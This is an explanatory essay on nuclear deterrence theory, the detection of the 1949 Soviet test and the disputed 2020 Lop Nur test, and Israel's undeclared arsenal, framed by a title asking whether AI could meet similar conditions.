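# Observability, Testing and Attribution in Nuclear Deterrence, and Whether AI Can Meet the Same Conditions

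## What others must know before a threat can deter them

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The weapons serve this purpose only while nobody fires them, so their effect depends heavily on what a possible attacker believes about them. Governments have formed such beliefs from test explosions, satellite photographs, treaty inspections and sometimes guesswork. Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could protect a weak state in the same way depends largely on whether outsiders can learn comparable things about the AI.

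It is hard to prove that deterrence worked, because nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 2* (2025), part of a course on nuclear strategy, compares looking for such proof to dividing by zero, since almost any answer can come out. Failures leave a clearer record, and some of the most instructive ones happened before nuclear weapons existed.

### Punishment, denial and the second strike

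A state can discourage an attack in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, so that even a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out these terms in 1961, though usage varies. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, used "deterrence" only for punishment and called denial "defence". The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortresses, was meant to work purely by denial, while nuclear missiles aimed at cities work purely by punishment because they do nothing to block an attack.

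Either kind of threat needs credibility, the degree to which the target believes that the threatening state can and will carry it out. The think tank Defense Priorities divides credibility into capability and will, and adds that the target must believe it will be spared if it holds back.

American planners learned that military forces may not deter an enemy who can destroy them first. In 1940 and 1941, the US Army sent B-17 bombers to Clark Field in the Philippines, and President Roosevelt moved most of the battle fleet from the West Coast to Pearl Harbor, both to make Japan hesitate. The bombers were parked wing tip to wing tip, which kept the taxiways clear for a quick departure but made them an easy target. Japan struck both places first. Nuclear Policy 101 concludes that the deployments had made a first strike more attractive, since one blow could remove the forces meant to retaliate.

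In 1941 the United States lacked a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack (in nuclear strategy, a nuclear attack). Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the same point to planners in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Washington sped up its bomber and missile programmes. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter objected that this confused matching an enemy with deterring one. A single outmoded atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete bomber, might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so deterrence depends on how many would survive an attack.

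### Why a small arsenal can be enough

Nuclear Policy 101 traces the idea of nuclear deterrence to a March 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain. They reasoned that no shelter could protect a population from a German atomic bomb and that the most effective reply was a counter-threat with a similar bomb. They concluded that Britain should start producing one even if it never intended to attack with it.

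After Hiroshima, J. Robert Oppenheimer, like many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb, saw it as a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. Otherwise, an attacker would gain little by destroying the other side's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attacker, who only had to believe there was a good chance of it. "The prediction is more important than the fact," Brodie wrote. He concluded that it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than its opponent.

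Waltz applied the argument to weak states facing strong ones. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, had given varying estimates of the damage needed to deter the Soviet Union, ranging from a fifth to a fourth of its population and from half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz thought such figures absurdly high, because he believed a government stops thinking about running risks once it has to wonder whether it will lose one city or two, or two or ten.

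In a 1979 study published under a pseudonym, Justin Galen doubted that China's nuclear forces could deter the Soviet Union. Galen credited China with 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, 60 to 80 intermediate-range missiles, and 80 obsolete bombers. The missiles were of doubtful reliability and accuracy, and the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually all of these forces. Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that locating *virtually* all of them was not good enough, because a few missiles might still hit Russian cities, and no political aim was worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, with Moscow perhaps to follow.

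This is the claim behind equalizing deterrence, in which a weaker state restrains a much stronger one because even a small retaliation would be intolerable. Past a low threshold, extra weapons add little deterrence. Jervis (1989), in *The meaning of the nuclear revolution*, made the related argument that the prospect of mutual destruction had changed what war could mean for the superpowers. An earlier Jervis article, *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, argued that military superiority no longer guarantees a decisive victory once each side can strike back after an attack. Advocates of nuclear superiority disagree, and hold that a larger and more flexible arsenal gives a state limited options that it can threaten more believably than the destruction of cities.

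Waltz conceded that a weak state needs some minimum force, though nobody can say exactly how large, and Wohlstetter's point means that only weapons that would survive an attack count toward it. One can also accept that small arsenals deter and still regret their spread. Waltz and Scott Sagan debated that separate issue in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with almost the same title, in which Sagan argued that more nuclear states would make the world less stable.

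### What the attacker is trying to find out

A state weighing an attack on a nuclear power must judge whether that power's weapons work, how many it has, and whether it could trace the attack. The first two questions concern observability, which is how well outsiders can establish that a capability exists, how good it is, and how much of it there is. The third concerns attribution, which is identifying the attacker with enough confidence to act.

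Doubt about whether a state's weapons work affects deterrence differently from doubt about how many it has. The first can only help the attacker, though a weapon may work without a prior test, as Waltz pointed out that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima did. Doubt about numbers can help the defender. Waltz imagined a small nuclear state deploying ten real weapons and ten dummies, and letting others infer that it had more.

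Brodie called the idea that a victim might not know its attacker "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". He reasoned that an attack must grow out of some grave and obvious hostility, and that with only two or three first-rank powers, the main rival would be unmistakable. Both reasons depended more on the world of 1946 than on the bomb itself. By 1981 Waltz was making a more modest claim. In response to fears that a state might set off a nuclear weapon anonymously, he argued that such a state "could not be sure of remaining unidentified" and would not dare to run the risk. In this argument, the attacker's uncertainty about staying anonymous is enough to deter it, even if the victim is not certain to identify it.

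Deterrence requires rivals to know that a force exists, but it is weakened if they also know where the force is. The standard example is a ballistic missile submarine on patrol. Rivals know that it exists and roughly what it carries, but not its position. The bombers at Clark Field lacked this protection because Japan knew exactly where they were.

According to Waltz, an attacker trying to destroy a small arsenal in a single strike would first need to know that the warheads were few, exactly how many there were, where each one was, and that nobody would move or fire them before the attack arrived. It would also have to be sure of all this. An attacker can know a force in considerable detail and still not know enough. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not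 guarantee the rest.

A state cannot deter anyone with a capability it hides entirely, a point made satirically in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Brodie also saw complete concealment as a danger to peace. He thought that if the powers agreed to ban atomic bombs and one of them secretly kept some, the result would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable, because the cheat could attack without fear of retaliation and its victims would not have known to be careful.

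### Why states do not simply tell each other

If deterrence needs others to know about a force, telling them about it is often not enough. Fearon (1995) explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which asks why wars in general happen. War is costly, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, yet they sometimes fail to reach it.

Suppose two states are bargaining over $100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each state $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from war (half of $100, minus $20), and any division that leaves each side more than $30 is better for both. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80, and they fight because no division of $100 can give both that much.

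Two rational governments with the same information should not disagree so badly about their chances. Fearon therefore traced the disagreement to private information, which is what leaders know about their own forces, plans or resolve that others do not. Private information alone does not explain a war, because both sides could gain by sharing it. They fail to share it because they have an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to discourage a challenge or win concessions. It may also hide its strength if showing it would expose its forces to attack or ruin its chance of a successful first strike. Other states know about these incentives, so they discount what it says.

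The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 illustrates the second motive. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. In the $100 example, those two estimates would lead Russia to hold out for $80 and Japan for $30, which is more than there is to divide. Japan could not close the gap by talking, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to succeed.

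Fearon's remedy is the costly signal, an act that a weaker or less determined state would not want to copy. Examples are building weapons, mobilising troops or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Such signals are informative because they burden the sender, and some raise the risk of war. A state with a small nuclear arsenal has both of the incentives Fearon describes, because it wants rivals to believe its weapons are real but not to learn enough to destroy them.

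Waltz's account, written fourteen years earlier, suggests why nuclear states might avoid the worst of this. In conventional war, governments are tempted to act on narrow estimates of advantage, which are easy to get wrong. With nuclear weapons, the possible loss is so large that even wide errors in the estimate would not change the decision. If that is right, how much others need to know depends on how much harm the weapon can do.

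### How much doubt a threat can survive

A simple inequality makes this dependence exact. A threat of punishment deters an attack if

p × q × r × C > G

Here p is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the defender's capability is real; q is the chance that the defender identifies the attacker; r is the chance that the defender retaliates once it has identified the attacker; C is the harm that retaliation would do; and G is what the attacker hopes to gain. The left side is the punishment the attacker should expect on average. The size of the arsenal mainly affects C, while the survival of the weapons and the will to use them affect r.

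Let C be 100 and G be 20, in arbitrary units, and let r be 0.5. An attacker who is nearly sure that the weapons work (p = 0.95) and that it will be caught (q = 0.98) expects a punishment of about 47, well above the gain, so deterrence holds. If p and q both fall to 0.5, the expected punishment drops to 12.5 and the attack looks worthwhile. If C, the threatened harm, then rises to 1,000, the expected punishment is 125 and deterrence holds again.

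Dividing both sides by C shows that the product of the three probabilities must exceed G/C, which is 0.2 when C is 100 and only 0.02 when C is 1,000. If r is 0.5 and p equals q, the attacker must put p and q each above about 63 per cent when C is 100, but only above 20 per cent when C is 1,000.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called this idea existential deterrence. It holds that the existence of weapons that might survive and might be used is enough to deter a nuclear attack, regardless of the details of doctrine or how many weapons each side has. The argument rests on a judgement about how political leaders value C. The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons* reported that in 1978 Bundy called the loss of even one city unthinkably horrifying and the think-tank analysts who set levels of acceptable loss "inhuman".

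The terms of the inequality may not be independent. A threat can become harder to believe as it becomes more terrible, especially when carrying it out would lead the attacker to strike again. If raising C from 100 to 1,000 also cuts r from 0.5 to 0.05, the expected punishment in the doubtful case is still 12.5. Waltz accepted this for blackmail and minor quarrels, where a nuclear threat is "simply incredible". But he thought r would stay high for a weak state defending its own territory, because it could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that others would readily believe it might use the bomb. The case for equalizing deterrence is therefore strongest when survival is at stake and weakens as the stakes shrink.

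The formula also assumes that an attacker who holds back loses nothing. A government that expects disaster if it waits may accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. Because everything on the left side is a belief, a threat can deter even if it is a bluff, and having a real weapon doesn't guarantee deterrence.

Its most serious omission is retaliation against the wrong party. The term q covers only the chance that the victim identifies the true culprit, but a victim that fails to do so may still strike someone else. Waltz raised the possibility with Libya, then under Muammar Qaddafi. If Libya had nuclear weapons and someone else attacked a third state anonymously, the victim might blame Libya and take the opportunity to strike it. Waltz found this reassuring because it would oblige Libya to be careful even in its rhetoric. But a state that expects to be blamed for others' attacks gains less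 from its own restraint, which weakens the assurance that Defense Priorities counts as part of any deterrent threat. Game theorists have since built formal models of the problem, mainly with cyberattacks in mind.

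## Detecting hidden nuclear tests: Semipalatinsk in 1949 and Lop Nur in 2020

A test explosion is the most direct evidence that a state's nuclear weapons work, and it is hard to hide. It shakes the ground, sends a pressure wave through the air and, unless rock seals it in, releases radioactive substances that hardly exist in nature. The Soviet Union tried to hide a test in 1949 and failed within weeks. The United States says China tried to hide one in 2020, but the public evidence has not settled whether it did.

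### How the United States found the first Soviet test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, but did not announce the test. President Truman disclosed it on 23 September.

Truman could do so because Dwight Eisenhower, then the US Army's chief of staff, had ordered the Army Air Forces in September 1947 to take responsibility for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Northrup and Rock, in an account for the CIA's in-house journal, recall that the order came without funding or priority. A Pentagon research committee under Oppenheimer later agreed to fund the collection of radioactive debris and research on how to tell explosions from earthquakes, but not further work on sound waves, which it thought too ambiguous at long range. A stopgap network began operating routinely in the spring of 1949, according to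 Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode.

The network relied mainly on weather planes. American tests in the Pacific in 1948 had shown that filter papers mounted outside an aircraft could catch bomb debris, and weather records suggested that air from the Soviet Union would drift east across the north Pacific. B-29s on regular weather flights carried filters through that air. Every three hours the crews depressurised the plane to change the paper, without knowing what it was for.

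By the end of August 1949 the system had produced 111 alerts but had not detected a bomb. Burr attributes the alerts to natural events such as earthquakes. Northrup and Rock add that some planes kept registering radioactivity because the American tests had contaminated them. At first a plane's filter had to reach 100 counts a minute to raise an alert, but on 1 August the Air Force lowered the threshold to 50.

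On 3 September 1949, a plane flying from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska collected the sample that triggered Alert 112. A filter paper exposed to the air for three hours at 18,000 feet gave 85 radioactive counts a minute. A month earlier that reading would have been too low to trigger an alert, though a second paper from the same flight gave 153. Technicians measured the first paper repeatedly to see how quickly its radioactivity faded, and the rate pointed to fresh fission products, the fragments left when heavy atoms split. A chart in the Washington analysis centre, taken from a recent intelligence briefing, gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test.

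The Air Force sent up more planes to find the rest of the cloud. Between 3 and 16 September it flew 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. The United States also warned Britain that the cloud would pass north of Scotland. British planes then took their own samples, which they might have missed without the warning because their next routine flight was not due until 14 September.

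Tracerlab, a private laboratory under contract to the Air Force, worked out the date of the explosion from the samples. Each fission product decays at its own rate, so the ratio between two of them works as a clock. If one has a half-life of T₁ days and the other a longer half-life of T₂, their ratio after t days is

R = R₀ × 2^(−t/T), where 1/T = 1/T₁ − 1/T₂

and R₀ is the ratio just after the explosion, which chemists know from earlier measurements. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days and ruthenium-103 one of about 39, so the ratio between them halves every 19.5 days. A sample in which it has fallen to 70 per cent of its starting value is about ten days old. The Air Force concluded that the explosion had happened between 27 and 30 August, and the US Weather Bureau reached nearly the same dates by tracing the winds backwards.

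The Air Force also concluded that the device was a plutonium bomb with a layer of uranium around the core. A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, reviewed the findings and judged that the debris was consistent with a bomb like the one the United States had tested at Alamogordo in 1945. Navy scientists found further confirmation in rainwater that had drained from an aluminium roof into a tank at a Navy station on Kodiak Island, Alaska. They separated plutonium from the water, and the mix of isotopes showed that the plutonium came from an explosion and not a reactor accident.

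Radiochemical analysis of the debris could not give the exact location or size of the blast. Analysts estimated both using acoustic detection, a method that Oppenheimer's committee had declined to fund. They at first found nothing useful in the acoustic records, but when they looked again they found weak signals at two stations. From these they placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk and put its yield at about 20 kilotons, the equivalent of 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

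The programme nearly stopped during this work. In mid-September, after a review of costs, the Pentagon's research board ordered a halt to further spending on detection. The Air Force office persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order because of what the office was then analysing.

### An estimate four years out

On 20 September, 17 days after the first radioactive filter and three days before Truman's announcement, the CIA's estimating office issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Earlier estimates had given mid-1950 as a remote possibility. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That is roughly true if one counts from mid-1950, but the date the CIA thought most likely was almost four years too late.

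Soviet security was very tight, so the analysts had little information. Burr notes that the estimating office also failed to consider considerable information from the CIA's own clandestine service about a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany. The plant made distilled calcium, which the Soviet programme needed to produce uranium metal. Such estimates depend on guesses about a closed programme and on which reports an office chooses to read. The filters instead measured a physical by-product that the Soviet Union could not contain, and they worked whether or not anyone expected a test.

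Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear work. They did not know that Washington had a surveillance system, and Truman's announcement probably stunned them. Their reply did not admit to a test and tried to give the impression that the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1947. Fearon's account of private information can explain both the concealment and the exaggeration. Hiding the test was a way to avoid provoking a stronger rival, while backdating the bomb made the Soviet Union look less vulnerable than it had been.

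The secrecy failed at its main purpose. The discovery helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive American military spending. But the bomb also made Stalin more confident in approving Kim Il-sung's plan to invade South Korea.

The samples did not show how many more bombs existed. In October 1949 US Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet Tu-4 bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, and it did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The test had raised the American estimate of p, the chance that the capability is real, to near certainty, but the size of the arsenal remained a guess that was years ahead of actual production.

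### A network to catch underground tests

In 1963 a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their testing underground. A well-sealed underground blast releases little debris, so monitors came to depend mostly on seismic waves.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so. An organisation in Vienna nevertheless runs the monitoring network the treaty calls for. According to Floyd (2026), the organisation's head, 307 of a planned 337 facilities are working. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

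The network can reliably identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Tests that nobody tries to hide are well above this size. CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) reports that more than 100 facilities detected North Korea's 2017 explosion within hours.

The 500-tonne threshold is a cautious worldwide figure, and seismologists can detect smaller explosions at sites they know well. Adding together the recordings from a station's many sensors strengthens the signal more than the random noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives the gain as the square root of the number of sensors, which makes a 16-sensor station up to four times as sensitive as a single instrument. Analysts can also search new recordings for the wave shape of an earlier event at the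 same spot, which lowers the threshold by about another factor of ten. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that this matching could reveal explosions of a few tonnes at known test sites. The Lop Nur case, however, depends on identifying what caused the event, which is harder than detecting it.

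### The allegation about 22 June 2020

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The next day, DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State* that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. DiNanno said China had hidden the explosions by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. In earlier reports, the US had only expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in the north-west.

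The test-ban organisation replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), which reported no event on the date of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement in rejecting the charge, in an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026). A ministry spokesman called the accusation groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

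On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, some 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, the American broadcaster NPR reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, but declined to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

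Floyd then said in a second statement that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Universal Time on the day in question. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the data were not enough to identify their cause with confidence. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned the events eleven days earlier. The two statements are compatible, though, because in the first Floyd denied only that any event looked like a nuclear test. That denial did not mean that the network had detected nothing, and it was not evidence that China was innocent.

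Seismologists try to tell explosions from earthquakes by the kinds of waves they make. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, which produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces strong sideways, or shear, waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found that compression waves dominated in the 2020 signal, as they would in an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same from one direction, and NORSAR had a good recording from only one station, so it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

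The two events have more than one possible explanation. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a research institute in Berlin, interprets the second event as the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion. That would reconcile Yeaw's single explosion with Floyd's two signals. However, Floyd's coordinates put the events about 60 kilometres apart, which is too far for this explanation to work unless the locations are badly wrong, which they may be. SWP also places the source beneath the test site with more confidence than the data allow. Osugi notes that Floyd's coordinates lie well over 100 kilometres from the site, and NORSAR thought the location too uncertain to determine.

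### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock. The blast vaporises the nearest rock, then crushes and cracks a much larger region around it. The sudden outward push of this broken material produces the seismic waves that distant stations record.

In a large cavity, the energy first spreads through the space inside, so the pressure that reaches the wall is much lower. If the rock can bear that pressure, the wall flexes and springs back without breaking. Little material moves, so the waves are weak. The average pressure depends on the yield divided by the cavity's volume, so to keep the pressure the same, the radius has to grow with the cube root of the yield. Kitov puts the radius for 1 kiloton at about 20 metres. By that rule, a 300-tonne test would need a radius of about 13 metres, or about 10,000 cubic metres of space, the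 volume of four Olympic swimming pools.

How much a cavity muffles an explosion varies widely. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, gives a factor of 70 as the best result on record, from a test in a salt dome, and expects a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov reports a factor of only 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-shaped cavities, since spherical cavities muffle best. The method has worked at least once, when a Soviet test in an old cavity at Azgir, in western Kazakhstan, escaped seismic detection outside the Soviet Union.

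Muffling a test in a cavity also carries risks for the tester. Hot gases can seep through cracks in hard rock to the surface, where air sampling can reveal the test. Thick salt seals and muffles better than hard rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the area's geology is suitable because of its salt lake, but China's past underground tests there took place in granite and other rock. The tester also cannot know in advance exactly how much a given cavity will muffle a given bomb.

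### How large a test the signal could hide

Finding the hidden yield takes two steps, one from magnitude to the yield of an ordinary test and another from there to the yield of a decoupled test. Seismologists have fitted the following relation to Soviet tests in the hard rock of Semipalatinsk:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A 500-tonne test, at the network's threshold, would have a magnitude of about 4.2. For a magnitude of 2.75, the relation gives 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tonnes. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which is easy to make with one station, changes the yield by a factor of 2.5, so the yield could be about 2 to 14 tonnes. The relation also comes from much larger explosions and may not hold well at this size. NORSAR's published range is 3 to 15 tonnes, and the State Department's estimate is 10 tonnes.

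Each entry in the table is one of these figures multiplied by a decoupling factor, which gives the yield in tonnes of TNT that could have produced the 2020 signal.

| Where the device was | Factor | Signal equal to 3 tonnes | Signal equal to 10 tonnes | Signal equal to 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight against the rock | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5–10 | 15–30 | 50–100 | 75–150 |
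| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–120 | 200–400 | 300–600 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210 | 700 | 1,050 |

SWP multiplies the middle figure by the hard-rock factor of 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tonnes, which it considers too much for a permitted experiment with conventional explosives. The calculation is correct for a decoupled test, but it is not evidence that one took place, because applying the factor already assumes that the explosion was in a cavity. Without that assumption, the signal fits a blast of a few tonnes or a small earthquake.

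The difference would matter to a weapon designer. The National Academies judged that tests below 100 tonnes can help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, while those between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton can help improve or confirm more advanced designs. The plausible range for 2020 includes yields above and below 100 tonnes.

### Looking for other evidence

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared satellite photographs of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but noted that the site is large, that China could have tested elsewhere on it, and that a test in a tunnel might leave no visible trace. Later satellite images show new tunnelling, roads and power lines at Lop Nur, but similar work has gone on at the American and Russian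 test sites.

As of March 2026, no government or monitoring body had announced detecting radioactive gas or particles from a test at Lop Nur in 2020, the kind of evidence that was decisive in 1949. The lack of such a detection is only weak evidence against a small explosion deep in rock.

Kitov searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals from a wide area around Lop Nur with wave shapes similar to those of 76 past events. The search found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the official bulletin listed only one for the whole period. Most occurred during working hours and near places with a history of activity, which suggests that they came from mines and quarries. Kitov did not identify any of them as a test. The result helps to explain why a single faint signal is weak evidence of a test, since the region produces many such signals and the official catalogue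 is complete only above about magnitude 4.

On-site inspections could provide more evidence, because a team could look for disturbed ground and sample escaping gas. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force. The Biden administration invited the other nuclear powers to observe the American test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

On 30 September 2026 NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site to study how to recognise decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). It added radioactive tracers and measured ground motion, sound, electromagnetic signals and the movement of gas. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes an earlier shot there, in October 2023, of 16.3 tonnes, close to the top of NORSAR's range for the Chinese signal. Shots in chambers of different sizes let scientists measure the effect of a cavity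 in hard rock. This may narrow the widest uncertainty in the table, but the 2020 event will still have only one good recording.

The public evidence shows that a Chinese test is possible, but it is much weaker than Yeaw's confidence suggests. The US government may know more from intelligence that it will not publish. If so, it has chosen to protect its sources even though this leaves others unconvinced.

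### The dispute over resuming tests

The accusation also bears on American policy. According to SWP, the US moratorium, in place since 1992, allows a return to testing if another state tests. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, soon played the announcement down, but DiNanno recalled it just before accusing China. By August 2026 it was still unclear whether US tests would follow.

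Supporters of testing argue that the plutonium in American warheads is ageing, that the computer models used in place of tests still rely on Cold War data, and that rivals may lose faith in weapons nobody has tested for decades. Opponents reply that the United States has the most to lose if testing resumes. It has carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China has carried out 45, most of them with poorer instruments. Chinese designers would therefore learn much more from a new test than American ones would. The United States has also run 34 plutonium experiments since 1992 that stop short of a chain reaction. These help scientists understand why a weapon works as well as whether it does. As for credibility, SWP answers that China and Russia are already deterred.

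A simple American test would take six to ten months to prepare, and one with full instruments would take two to three years. Other countries might test sooner. After Trump's announcement, Russia's defence minister proposed preparing the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported the United Nations disarmament chief's warning that any new test could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. Russia and China deny that they have tested.

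### Who learns from a test

The tester's own scientists learn the most from a test, whether or not anyone else detects it. Rivals may learn that a bomb went off, roughly how powerful it was and, if debris escapes, what it was made of. They do not learn how many more bombs the tester has or whether a missile can carry one.

In 1949 the Soviet Union had no control over how much of this evidence reached Washington, because it did not know that anyone was sampling the air. Its spies at the British embassy later found out how the Americans had detected the test. A state that wants to test in secret today knows much more, because the test-ban organisation publishes its detection threshold and decades of literature describe how to stay below it. The state would have to keep the explosion small and dig a large cavity to muffle it, without being sure that the cavity would work. A tester therefore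 has some control over whether others detect an explosion at the lowest yields, but very little at the yield of the 1949 bomb.

A secret test may improve a state's weapons, but it also can't show other governments that they work, which is one of the main reasons to test. If China did test in 2020, it stood to gain data and lost little by hiding the test, because it had already carried out 45 known tests and few governments doubted that its bombs would explode. A state with no known tests would lose much more by hiding one.

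An enemy can sometimes provide the publicity instead. Truman's announcement persuaded the world of a Soviet bomb more effectively than a boast from Moscow could have, because the American government had no wish to admit that it had lost its monopoly. But other states have a reason to discount the 2026 accusation, even if it is true, because it came from a government that had already said it wanted to test again.

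## Deterrence with and without a test: Israel, South Africa and North Korea

In August 1945, the United States dropped a type of bomb on Hiroshima that nobody had ever exploded. It fired one piece of enriched uranium down a gun barrel into another, and its designers trusted this method enough to use it without a test. Three weeks earlier, at Alamogordo, they had tested a plutonium bomb that worked by implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Implosion was so hard to get right that they wanted proof it would work.

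The Hiroshima bomb worked, but it could not have deterred Japan before it was dropped, because Japan's leaders did not know it existed. Deterrence depends on others believing in a weapon, not just on whether it works, and a test is only one way to convince them. Israel has sustained the belief that it has nuclear weapons for more than half a century without ever acknowledging a test.

### How the world came to believe in an Israeli bomb

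Since the mid-1960s, Israel has promised that it "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". It neither confirms nor denies having them, a policy that scholars call opacity. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen, 2019) reports that Israel assembled its first crude devices just before the Six-Day War of June 1967. By 1970 other countries openly accepted that it could make nuclear weapons, although it had not carried out a full-yield test.

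The most visible evidence was a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, which Israel built with French help and which American officials identified in 1960. American scientists visited it eight times between 1961 and 1969. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes how the staff spent weeks before each visit disguising the site to hide a six-storey underground plant that separated weapons-grade plutonium from used reactor fuel. In April 1967, after the plant had been running for about a year, the visitors reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. Israel assembled two or three bombs about a month later.

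A secret American intelligence report of December 1960 correctly stated that the project included a separation plant, but later estimates treated the matter as unsettled (Burr and Cohen, 2024, *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*). In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel could assemble weapons within six to eight weeks. The bureau's chief doubted the claim, but Israel had its devices in less than three months.

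In May 1967 an Israeli army colonel, Yitzhak Ya'akov, drew up a contingency plan to fly a nuclear device by helicopter to an empty part of the Sinai desert and explode it there as a demonstration if Israel's existence was in danger. The chief of staff approved the plan, which became public only in 2017. The plan suggests that these officers did not expect a secret bomb to stop an invading army.

Washington's doubts faded in 1968, partly because of a disagreement over the word "introduce" in Israel's promise. Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant while they were negotiating the sale of Phantom jets. Warnke thought that having the parts of a bomb was enough to break the promise. Rabin said that only a test or a public acknowledgement would break it. A country without a bomb would have had little need for such a narrow definition,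 and Warnke concluded that Israel already had a bomb.

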